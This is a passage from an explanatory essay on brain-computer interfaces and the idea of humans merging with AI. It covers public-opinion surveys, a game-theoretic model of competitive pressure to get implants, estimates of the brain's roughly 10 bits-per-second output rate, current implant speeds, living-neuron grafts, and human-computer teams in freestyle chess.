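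The risk to privacy is harder to assess. Someone who breaks into a phone can read what its owner has written, but an implant might also reveal what the owner considered writing and decided against. How much it could reveal depends on where the electrodes are. Neuralink's current device records activity linked to intended movements, which reveals little about a person's politics or love life. The AI implants that Kurzweil describes would need access to much more brain activity, and they would send signals to the brain as well as record from it. An intruder or the manufacturer could therefore alter the owner's brain activity as well as monitor it. An owner who stopped trusting the implant would have to rely on its off switch, because it couldn't be left in another room like a phone.

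### What people tell surveys

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022, is the usual baseline for public opinion. Pew surveyed 10,260 American adults in autumn 2021 about a brain chip that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Twenty per cent said they would want one, and 78 per cent said they would not. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent thought it would be a good idea, and the rest were unsure.

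Support for brain implants in Pew's survey depended on their purpose. Implants to help paralysed people move were favoured by 77 per cent of respondents, and implants for mental decline in old age by 64 per cent. Only 25 per cent favoured using them to search the internet by thought, while 42 per cent were against it. That last use is the closest to what Musk and Kurzweil want to offer healthy people.

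About half of respondents thought that if brain chips became common, hackers would get at people's information "a lot" of the time, and about as many thought unwanted changes to the brain would happen that often. Some 78 per cent expected people to start using the chips before anyone fully understood the effects on health.

Press coverage made the public sound keener than this. *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) reported that six in ten Americans would consider a chip if they could turn it on and off. Pew had actually asked whether such a switch would make the widespread use of chips more acceptable. The 59 per cent who said it would did not necessarily want a chip themselves.

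Pew had asked a similar question in 2016, when 32 per cent wanted the enhancement and 66 per cent did not, according to UPI (2016). The wording was different, so the drop from 32 to 20 per cent may not reflect a change of opinion, but there is no sign of growing enthusiasm. In February 2024, just after Arbaugh's operation, YouGov asked adults in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider a brain chip if it came on the market, and one in five said they would. The share was 11 per cent in both Britain and the United States and 38 per cent in India, where YouGov surveyed only people in cities.

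*Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful survey for comparing an implant with an outside device. The British survey asked 806 adults which kind of BCI they would consider in various circumstances. The figures below are shares of all 806 people, and rows can add up to more than 100 per cent because respondents could choose both kinds.

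| Reason for having a BCI | Would consider an implant | Would consider a device without surgery | Would consider neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete paralysis | 78% | 51% | 8% |
| Parkinson's disease | 65% | 59% | 7% |
| Dementia | 52% | 64% | 10% |
| Weakness in arms or legs | 22% | 79% | 12% |
| Depression | 11% | 60% | 36% |
| Better memory or attention | 13% | 48% | 45% |
| Greater strength or speed | 11% | 38% | 57% |

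People become much less willing to have surgery as their need for it becomes less desperate. They were about as reluctant to have an implant for depression as for a better memory, so their willingness does not depend only on whether the implant treats an illness. These answers are consistent with people comparing an implant with the alternatives, since depression has other treatments and complete paralysis has very few.

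When El-Osta and colleagues asked what would put people off an implant, 74 per cent chose the risk of the operation, 67 per cent the cost, and 64 per cent the risk of the operation to remove it. Fewer chose hacking (36 per cent) or access to personal data (21 per cent). The researchers recruited mostly through a website for paid survey-takers, and two-thirds of the sample were atheists. Pew found less religious people more open to brain chips, so the British figures probably overstate acceptance, if anything.

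Patients are more willing than healthy people to have an implant. In *Perception of brain-computer interface implantation surgery for motor, sensory, and autonomic restoration*, Lin, Tran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 people in the United States who had had a stroke or a spinal cord injury. They described an electrode grid on the surface of the brain and asked how likely each person would be to have it implanted to regain a particular ability. The share who were moderately or very likely to agree ranged from 70 per cent for basic grasping to 98 per cent for bladder and bowel control. Most would have gone ahead even though 77 per cent were worried about surgical complications and 62 per cent about the device's durability.

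### What their answers can predict

The people surveyed did not have to commit to getting an implant. Lin and colleagues expect far fewer of their patients to go through with surgery than said they would, because people often fail to act on their intentions about health. They add that people who intend to do something are still more likely to do it than those who don't. Interviews also give people time to reconsider. *Factors influencing the social acceptance of brain-computer interface technology*, a study of the Chinese public, notes that in long interviews people often start by accepting BCIs and end up rejecting them.

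The questions also present the device favourably. Pew asked about a chip that works as intended, whereas a real one would cost money, cause complications in some patients, and might disappoint. On the other hand, most respondents knew little about the subject. Only 5 per cent of Pew's respondents had heard a lot about it, and 65 per cent of the British sample had never heard of BCIs. People who have never met anyone with an implant cannot easily predict how they would feel once several of their colleagues had one.

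For these reasons, the surveys are a better guide to which uses people prefer than to how many people would get an implant. In every survey that compares the two, people prefer restoring a lost ability to improving a healthy one. It would be reckless to forecast that 20 per cent of Americans will get a chip, but that share is about 50 million adults. If one in a hundred of them followed through, half a million people would have implants, several thousand times as many as today. The figures are much stronger evidence against a general merger of humanity with AI than against a large minority of early users.

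Healthy people accept surgery for things they want. Millions have cosmetic operations every year, and many have laser eye surgery although glasses would correct their sight. The laser patients count against Alexander's claim that people leave a job to an outside tool when the tool does it just as well, because they take a small risk with their eyes to be rid of a daily nuisance. But laser surgery leaves nothing in the eye to maintain, replace or hack. A brain implant would bring those burdens, so it would have to be much more useful than laser surgery, or much safer than it is now, to make up for them.

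### Whether competition would force the choice

People who don't want an implant may still feel that they have to get one if rivals at work have one and do better. In a Pew survey, six in ten Americans said that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if the chips became widespread.

Suppose Anna and Ben are equally good at their jobs and are competing for a promotion worth 10 points to either. Each can get an implant whose risks and burdens take away 3 points. If neither has one, each has an even chance of promotion, worth 5 points on average. If only Anna has one, she is certain to win and ends up with 10 minus 3, or 7, while Ben gets nothing. If both have one, their chances are even again, but each loses 3 points to the implant and is left with 2 on average.

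| | Ben has no implant | Ben has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna has no implant** | Anna 5, Ben 5 | Anna 0, Ben 7 |
| **Anna has an implant** | Anna 7, Ben 0 | Anna 2, Ben 2 |

Anna is better off with the implant whether or not Ben has one. She gets 7 points instead of 5 if he doesn't, and 2 instead of 0 if he does. The same is true for Ben, so both have the operation, and each ends up 3 points worse off than if both had refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It defeats the simple argument that people will refuse implants because they dislike them, since Anna and Ben may dislike theirs very much and still get them.

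The result depends on how large an advantage the implant gives. Let V be the value of the promotion, c the cost of the implant, and p the chance that someone with an implant beats someone without. If Ben has no implant, getting one raises Anna's chance from ½ to p. If he has one, getting her own raises it from 1 − p to ½. The increase is p − ½ in both cases, so she should have the operation only if

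c < (p − ½) × V.

In the example p was 1, and the right-hand side came to 5, above the cost of 3. If the implant gave her only a 60 per cent chance of beating Ben, the right-hand side would be 1, and neither of them should get one.

Competition could spread brain implants among healthy people if the implants offered a large advantage over the best external devices. A person without an implant can still use the same AI on a phone, so if an implant adds little, competition gives people a strong reason to use AI but only a weak reason to put it in their heads.

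The argument also fails if later implants are much better. Anna could get the first model, and Ben could wait two years and overtake her with the third. It also fails if the employer gives the whole job to an AI, because then neither of them can win the promotion.

Rules could also change the result. Sports authorities ban drugs partly because athletes would otherwise feel obliged to take them. Pew mentions that some American states have already forbidden employers to require implants. Such a law would not fully protect Ben, because his employer could obey it and still promote Anna for working faster. A ban on implants would protect him, but companies in other countries might not be subject to it, and governments that feared falling behind a rival state would hesitate to pass one.

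Workers do not always compete for a fixed reward. If implants made two rival workers more productive, their employer might pay both of them more, and both could be better off despite having had the operation. In Pew's survey, 62 per cent of respondents thought that widespread use of the chips would make people more productive at work, although only 24 per cent thought it would improve their decisions. Competition could give people a reason to get implants, but that argument relies mostly on an advantage that nobody has yet demonstrated in a healthy person.

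### Devices that need no surgery

The operation is the main deterrent, so several companies want to do without it. In Pew's survey, 53 per cent said they would find chips more acceptable if doctors could put them in place without surgery. In the British survey, nearly four times as many people would consider an external device for better memory or attention as would consider an implant. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) reports a poll of 500 American consumers in which 39 per cent were interested in wearing sensors for sleep, focus or mood, and 29 per cent in controlling devices by thought. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which as an investor has an interest in finding a market, ran the poll.

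Merge Labs, Altman's company, has the most money of the three ventures discussed here. It had raised about $250 million by its launch in January 2026. It proposed to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to use ultrasound to carry signals to and from deep regions of the brain. This was a research programme, not a product. If it works, it could reach far more of the brain than a few electrode threads do, but delivering molecules to neurons is also a medical intervention with its own risks.

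Bridge Neurotech, Biederman's company, wants to read brain activity through the skull with ultrasound and have AI models decode the images. The technique, functional ultrasound imaging, tracks changes in blood flow that accompany the firing of neurons. Constantin reports that Bridge announced $13.5 million in funding in October 2026 and was enrolling volunteers in California for its first human study, in which they would do simple tasks while the device measured their brain activity. The study is open to healthy adults and to people whose surgeons have replaced part of the skull with certain synthetic materials. A company could not easily recruit healthy adults if it had to open their skulls. Biederman had earlier led work on a miniature ultrasound device for imaging the human brain. The study is meant to find out whether Bridge's device can read enough through an intact skull.

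Subsense, the company that Kurzweil advises, is further from a product. It has raised $27 million and is still testing its inhaled nanoparticles on mice. Oreskovic calls the method "still quite invasive" although it involves no surgery. A user could take off the magnetic cap at night, but that would not remove the particles from their brain. Anyone worried about long-term effects would want to know how long the particles stay there and what they do, which experiments on mice can only partly show.

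Some people may be reluctant to use a BCI even if it doesn't require surgery. In *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) gave 1,142 people in Germany one of twelve descriptions of a futuristic wearable BCI. The devices helped with sight, concentration or hand control, and either restored a lost ability, preserved a normal one, or raised it above normal. On average, people were mildly willing to use the device, at 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were less willing if it affected concentration than if it affected sight or hand control, and more willing if it restored a lost ability.

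Wehrle and colleagues found that people's moral judgements, such as whether using the device was fair or right, statistically accounted for these differences. This suggests that some people object to using a machine to improve a healthy mind even when it requires no surgery. The inference is uncertain because the researchers could randomly assign the descriptions but not the moral judgements. Someone who found the concentration device creepy or pointless may have rated it less ethical for that reason.

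A wearable device, such as a cap that comes off, is an ordinary external tool. Buying one would therefore fit the pattern Alexander describes, yet the wearer might still achieve light integration. Because a cap has so few drawbacks for its wearer, it would need to be only slightly better than a phone at some task.

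## How much a brain-computer interface can add to thinking

How much a brain-computer interface could improve on a phone depends on what slows people down when they work with a computer. Musk thinks it is how slowly they can give the computer information.

### Musk's tertiary layer

Musk gave the fullest version of his argument to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in 2017 in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk starts from a simplified brain with two layers. The limbic system produces hunger, fear and other drives, and the cortex plans and reasons. The two layers often conflict, yet a person still feels like one person. Musk thinks phones and computers already make up a third, or tertiary, layer, which stores information and calculates for people. In his view, this layer feels separate only because the connection is slow, especially when sending information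 out of the brain. People can take in a whole screen but type their replies with two thumbs. He thinks speech is little better, because a speaker has to compress a rich concept into a few words and the listener has to unpack it. He argues that a fast enough link would let people transmit the concept itself, and that an AI connected to them this way would become part of them.

Urban tried to work out what this would feel like in a passage quoted in niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. People say "I'm hungry" rather than attributing the hunger to their limbic system. In the same way, someone whose AI had just solved a problem would say "Aha! I got it." If the AI disagreed with a plan, its owner would feel in two minds about it. At first Urban could only imagine a voice in his head, which still seemed like somebody else, but he later decided that the AI would be him. He called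 the device a wizard hat and, in a passage reproduced by New Savanna (2020), described it as an interface to the whole brain that feels as much a part of its owner as the cortex does.

niplav points out a weakness in the comparison with the limbic system. A powerful AI might be a planner with its own goals that is cleverer than the cortex, and the limbic system is not. Musk also told Urban that healthy people could be getting implants within eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said in 2017 that this would not happen, and Neuralink still has no trial for healthy people.

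Musk says that the body slows human output, and that removing this delay would turn a tool into a part of the person. Researchers have measured how fast human output is.

### How to count bits

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among 8 equally likely options is worth 3 bits, because three such questions can settle it, and in general a choice among n of them is worth log₂ n bits. When some options are likelier than others, the average value of a choice is its entropy:

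H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each option and the sum runs over all of them. A predictable message has low entropy. After a "q" in an English word, the "u" tells the reader almost nothing.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses the game Twenty Questions to make a first estimate of the speed of thought. One player thinks of a thing, and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million things (2²⁰). If the guesser usually wins, the thinker must have picked one item from about a million in the few seconds allowed, a rate of 10 bits per second or less.

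Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is 2 words a second, or about 10 keystrokes if a word has 5 letters. It would be easy to overestimate the information in each keystroke. A keyboard with 50 keys seems to offer log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, but only if every key is equally likely to come next. English is so predictable that each letter is worth only about 1 bit on average, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, found in 1951. The typist's rate is therefore

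2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second.

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Meister explained the result to The Transmitter by saying that in one second a typist can produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters. That is about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key and whether the typist yawns or blinks, because none of this changes the text.

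### The same limit in other tasks

A typist's fingers might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so the competitor absorbed 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second. This rate was close to the typist's, even though the hands were hardly involved at that stage.

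Memory contests with a longer delay give similar figures, which counts against the objection that having to memorise the cube slowed the competitor down. In Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled pack and reproduce its order five minutes later. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder learned one in 12.74 seconds.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
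| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 12 |
| Following a talk in English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

The figures vary by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is only approximate. The higher figures are partly due to method. Zheng and Meister note that the speech estimate still includes much of the predictability that they removed from the typing estimate. But even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses collect. A single cone, a light-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. For comparison, The New York Times (2024) put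 the download speed of a typical American home at about 262 million bits per second. If the senses collect a billion bits per second and behaviour expresses 10, the brain discards all but one bit in a hundred million.

Much of this reduction happens early. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. In *The restless brain*, the neurologist Marcus Raichle reports that about 10 billion bits per second reach the retina, a million leave it, 10,000 arrive at the input layer of the visual cortex, and conscious awareness handles 100 or fewer. Raichle's figure for the optic nerve is a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's, but they agree that very little gets through to awareness.

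Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for people's belief that their inner life is far richer than anything they can say. A person could think or do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if they could do them all at once, but they do them one at a time. Vision produces a similar illusion. The whole scene seems sharp because the eyes can move to any part of it, but dinner guests who shut their eyes can describe very little of the table. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits per second, and they therefore suggest that he use a telephone instead.

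### What the critics count

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" in the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. He and Andrew Pruszynski argued the point in a published reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). Someone who walks across rough ground while talking continually adjusts dozens of muscles in response to signals from the eyes, joints and inner ear. Zheng and Meister count only choices that change the result of a task, so they would include the conversation and perhaps the destination. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski also count the control that keeps the walker upright.

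In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle estimates that human posture conveys about 465 bits per second. Angle runs the implant company Paradromics, so he has an interest in demand for fast interfaces. He takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each of them 10 positions, and samples them 10 times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). This calculation treats every posture as equally likely at every moment, but a leg that is halfway through a step has few places to go. The true figure must therefore be lower, though it could still be well above 10 bits per second.

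The critics are probably right that the brain as a whole works faster than 10 bits per second. This does little to support Musk's argument, because people don't need to tell an AI about processes such as the corrections their ankles make to keep them balanced. His argument requires people to have a fast stream of thoughts that they want to express but cannot. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, observes that existing measurements do not rule this out, since all of them come from people using an ordinary body to do a fixed task. The speedcubers are some evidence against it. If their minds ran far ahead of their hands, they should need much less time to study the cube than to turn it, but they spend about the same time on each.

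Angle's better objection is that an interface carrying only decisions leaves out experience. In a fairground game, a screen might show a cat or a dog, and the player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat and the right hoop for a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could send that decision through a very simple implant and have a robot throw the ball, but would miss everything that makes the game fun. Similarly, reading about the Grand Canyon is not like seeing it. The objection is a good reason to build fast interfaces for people who have lost their sight or movement, and perhaps one day for entertainment, but not a reason to expect faster thinking.

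### What implants can read today

Researchers usually test a cursor by asking the user to click on highlighted squares in a grid, one after another. In a grid of 1,024 squares, each correct click is worth 10 bits, so one correct click a second gives 10 bits per second, minus a penalty for mistakes. In 2017 a Stanford team's best volunteer reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In January 2026 Neuralink announced that several of its participants had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people manage with a mouse. One of them, Nick, exceeded 10 within his first week, as the enthusiasts' site Tesla North relayed in *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

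Speech implants record from brain areas that control the mouth and throat while the user tries to talk, and software turns the signals into sounds and then words. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS, has used one at home for nearly two years. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that he has produced more than 1.9 million words with it, at about 56 a minute. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he works full time and does not need researchers present to use it. The 99 per cent accuracy in the title was measured in controlled tests. Two systems from 2023 reached 62 and 78 words a minute in the laboratory.

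Other implants decode attempted hand movements. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* describes two paralysed people who typed by trying to move their fingers over an imaginary keyboard. They typed up to 110 characters a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares this with older systems in which users picked out letters with a cursor.

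The table converts text to bits at 1 bit per letter, the same rate used for the typist. The cursor figures are not strictly comparable with the text figures, because the squares are highlighted at random, while letters in English are partly predictable.

| Task | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, best volunteer in 2017 | – | 3.7 |
| Cursor, Neuralink participant in 2026 | – | over 10 |
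| Able-bodied person with a mouse | – | 8–10 |
| Attempted handwriting, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Attempted typing | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Attempted speech, Harrell at home | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Attempted speech, laboratory, 2023 | 62–78 words a minute | 5.2–6.5 |
| Able-bodied fast typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Able-bodied narrator | 160 words a minute | 13 |

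These results are wonderful for people who cannot speak, and they are still improving. In November 2026 a Shanghai team announced that a woman with ALS could communicate in Mandarin through two wireless implants, one of which reads the tones that distinguish Mandarin words. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) gives her speed as about 80 characters a minute when she tried to speak aloud and 110, with lower accuracy, when she spoke silently. Her rate can't be compared directly with those in the table because a Chinese character carries more information than a letter. The same month, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that they could turn brain signals directly into a voice. One patient, a trained singer, sang a scale, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak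 and sing* (2026).

None of these interfaces would take a healthy person far beyond what hands and voice already do. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the record for cursor control by orders of magnitude in the coming years. That record has roughly tripled since 2017 and now about matches an ordinary mouse, as we would expect if the limit had become how fast the user can choose.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of over 200 bits per second for the company's Connexus implant, which seems to break the pattern. But that figure comes from a benchmark of how much information the device can carry, and no person was choosing what to say at that rate. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first participant had used Connexus to talk to her grandchildren on the phone, but it gave no rate for the conversation.

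High-capacity implants are still worth building. Angle compares them with a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate has only a few characters. An implant may have to record from thousands of neurons to find the 10 bits its user intends. Jiang adds that more electrodes also pick up more activity that the user never meant to express, such as a word they considered and dropped or a movement they stopped. Software can use these signals to predict what the user wants and save them some effort, but the user still needs time to decide which prediction they mean.

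### What implants can write

Musk's third layer would also have to send its answers back into the brain, and writing to the brain is much less advanced than reading from it. Engineers can train a decoder to interpret a noisy signal by comparing it with what the user was trying to do, and a rough sample of the neurons is often enough. To write a thought, they would have to know which neurons to stimulate and in what pattern, and an electrode tends to activate whatever cells lie near it.

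The successes so far are in the senses. Cochlear implants, with only about twenty electrodes, let many deaf people follow speech once the brain has learned to interpret the signal. Stimulating the part of the cortex that handles touch can give a paralysed person some feeling from a robot arm, and a study that Jiang cites found that this feedback improves their control of it. Efforts to restore vision have been less successful. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that, after decades of work, every patient with a retinal implant remained legally blind. In a more encouraging trial published in 2025, a newer retinal implant called PRIMA let most participants who completed the trial read letters again, although their vision was far short of normal.

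All these devices supply a sensation, which the brain has to interpret. Nobody has yet written a fact, an argument or even the answer to a sum into a human brain. Skills look even harder to transfer, because they depend on the body as well as the brain. A pianist's ability depends on the length of the fingers, the strength of particular muscles and years of corrected mistakes, so the activity of one pianist's cortex would not fit another person's hands if it were copied into that person's brain. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but not replace it, and leaves open whether factual knowledge could ever be written directly.

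### Bostrom's objections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised two objections in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that do not depend on how good the hardware is. The first is that people already have a very fast input in their eyes. By his figure, the retina can send nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex evolved to extract meaning from them. Learning is limited by how fast the brain makes sense of data. Receiving a page of algebra a thousand times faster would not help a student who struggles to understand it. To use the extra data, the student would need upgrades to nearly all the parts of the brain that do the understanding. Bostrom remarks that a prosthesis for the whole brain would just be an artificial intelligence, which would not need to be inside a skull.

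Musk hopes an interface could transmit meaning directly instead of data. Bostrom's other objection is that brains have no common format for ideas. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas through its own experiences, and spreads an idea over large, overlapping groups of neurons. The pattern that stands for "bank" in one person's brain would mean nothing in another's. Two brains therefore need a shared code that one can translate its thoughts into and the other can translate back, and language is already such a code. A machine could in principle do the translating, but it would need such detailed knowledge of both brains that its designers would probably know how to build an AI from scratch.

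This second objection has weakened a little since 2014. AI systems now learn to translate between codes that nobody has written down, and speech decoders adapt to an individual's brain from recordings of that person. Bostrom might reply that this confirms his point, because capable AI arrived before the interface did. Speech decoders also have training data that a translator of thoughts would lack, since researchers can find out which sentence Harrell was trying to say, but nobody has a transcript of an unspoken thought.

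### What an instant link would save

Even a perfect link would speed up only part of the work. Suppose that an analyst takes an hour to write a report with an AI's help. Typing requests and other passing of messages takes 5 minutes, and the other 55 go on reading, thinking and deciding. An implant that made the messages instantaneous would cut the job to 55 minutes, so the analyst would work 60 ÷ 55, or 1.09, times as fast. If messages take up a fraction f of the time, an instant link makes the whole job

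1 ÷ (1 − f)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as a case of Amdahl's law. To double the analyst's speed, the link would have to eliminate messages that filled half of the hour.

In some jobs, people may spend most of their time expressing ideas they already have. An architect might spend 40 minutes of an hour describing a building that they can already picture, and an instant link would cut that hour's work to 20 minutes. This assumes that the architect's mental picture is complete. If people overestimate the detail in their mental images, as they do the detail in what they see, the architect spends much of the 40 minutes working out what the building looks like, and no link would save that time.

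Licklider found that clerical work took up most of his thinking time. A computer on a desk saves that time just as well as one connected to the brain, because the computer does the work itself.

A gain of 9 per cent is a poor reason for brain surgery, and it is far smaller than the growth in intelligence by a factor of millions that Kurzweil predicts. Two rivals for a promotion might still both pay for it if an implant were as safe and cheap as a pair of glasses.

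### From the calculator to a merged mind

Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten with the example of a calculator implanted in the head. Someone using an ordinary calculator has to notice that a sum needs doing, choose the numbers, type them in, read the answer and work out what follows. The implant removes only the need to type and read, which saves perhaps three seconds but doesn't make its owner any better at seeing which sum to do.

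Those three seconds may matter more than the example suggests. People do things much more often when they take almost no effort. Tetris players, for instance, rotate pieces on the screen because it is quicker than doing it in their heads. If people could do arithmetic and consult dictionaries and maps as quickly as they remember things, they might do so in the middle of a thought, where today they guess. That would be a real improvement, and it is the best argument for light integration. But earphones or glasses with a good AI in them can provide much of it, and the companies trying to build brain interfaces without surgery would compete to provide the rest.

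Deep integration would take much more than connecting the brain to a fast calculator. In Urban's picture, the AI's owner never asks it a question. The AI would therefore have to follow a thought while it was still forming, which means reading activity all over the brain and not only in the areas that control the hands and mouth. It would have to translate its contribution into a form that particular brain could use and deliver it to the right neurons in time to affect the next thought. Because the brain changes as it learns, the AI would have to keep relearning how the brain encodes information. When the cortex and the AI disagreed, something would have to decide between them. A higher data rate would not by itself provide any of this, just as a better telephone line does not turn two callers into one mind. niplav, who makes a related point about safety, could find no published explanation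 of how merging would work beyond faster interaction.

This is why Alexander says that merging would mean rewiring every section of the brain. Premise 2, that an interface adds little to the same tool outside the head, is well supported for any device that carries messages, but has not been tested for a device that does something else.

### Interfaces made from living neurons

The best reply to the premise is that future interfaces need not carry messages. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, which together produce one stream of thought rather than exchanging messages. If engineers could connect a machine to the cortex with something like those fibres, the machine might take part in the brain's thinking as each half does in the other's. Wires are a poor way to do this because each one displaces tissue and the brain tolerates only a limited number, whereas neurons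 grow connections by themselves.

On 17 November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent on an interface of this kind. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains the design. Technicians grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they form an extra layer that the patent calls "layer zero". Over several weeks the cells grow fibres into the brain and connect with the neurons there. Added genes make the cells glow when they fire and also let light trigger them, so a camera above the graft can record their activity and a light source can stimulate them. Another version tethers the cells to electrodes.

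In experiments reported in the patent, researchers placed neurons from mouse embryos on the brains of adult mice, under a glass window. By about four weeks, the graft's activity resembled that of ordinary cortex. Eleven mice then learned to raise or lower a tone by changing the activity of chosen cells in the graft, with water as the reward. As a group, they did better than chance by the third day. Sending information into the brain through the graft was harder. Only three of seven mice learned to respond reliably when light activated the graft, and they needed an average of 21 days of training. According to the patent, the others failed because too few of the cells had taken up the light-sensitive gene.

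Two of the patent's twelve inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, left to found Science Corporation, which has raised more than $900 million and is developing its own version. Its researchers put about 90,000 mouse neurons into tiny wells on a piece of glass, one per well, and placed the glass on the brain, cells down. Three weeks later, about half of the wells still held living neurons. Five of nine mice learned to signal when light switched the cells on, and they learned as fast as mice whose own brain cells responded to light. Inside BCI notes that Neuralink has not said whether it is still working on its design.

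These experiments show that transplanted cells can survive, connect and pass signals in both directions, but the signals were very simple. A mouse that reports whether a light is on has received one bit, and it had to learn what the bit meant, just as it would have to learn the meaning of a sound. Bostrom anticipated this kind of interface as well. He asked why, if the brain is flexible enough to make sense of a new input to the cortex, we wouldn't show it the same information as a pattern on the retina and avoid the operation.

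One possible answer is that whatever arrives through the eyes has to compete for attention, and people can attend to only one thing at a time. A graft in the right place might get around that limit, but nobody knows whether it could, because nobody knows what causes the limit. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be less puzzling if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and called their inability to do so a deep mystery. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suspected that there is a natural speed limit that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass". The two halves of the brain also grew up connected, an advantage that an adult with a graft would lack. Vinge had something similar in mind when he suggested linking machines to the brains of embryos.

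Hodak hopes to test a living-neuron device in a person within 16 months and has chosen a first disease, which he has not named. If the patient learns to use the device as Harrell uses his implant, it will be a better form of light integration. It would support Musk's picture only if it let someone solve a problem with an AI better than the same person could by reading the AI's answers on a screen.

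## Whether a human still adds anything to a stronger AI

A better link between a person and an AI is worth having only while the person adds to what the AI could do alone. Alexander's fourth premise is that people will stop adding anything before anyone can build a deeply integrated mind. He relies on chess, where computers overtook people long enough ago for us to see what happened next.

### Human-computer teams in chess

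Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, narrowly beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes an opponent that evaluated 200 million moves a second and did not play like a person. He suggested that humans and computers might play as partners instead. This idea grew into freestyle chess, in which players may use any programs and human helpers.

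Two amateurs from New England, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle chess tournament in June 2005. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually above 2500. Using three computers, they beat teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Neither of the two competing versions of Hydra, a chess computer built on special hardware, reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Kasparov concluded, and De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) repeat in the Harvard Business Review, that a weak player with a computer and a good way of working beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a computer and a worse way of working. Cramton and Stephen contributed skill in using programs, but very little chess judgement of their own.

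Chess programs, which players call engines, soon became more competitive. The team that won the second tournament in the series, in April 2006, relied on the engine Hydra, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). An engine running alone on 32 processors came first in the qualifier for the sixth tournament, according to Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. But human-computer teams, or centaurs, took the leading places in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

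The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later used a stronger engine to judge the moves from these years. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports that freestyle players gave 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with that engine's choices. But their errors were slightly larger than those of computers playing alone.

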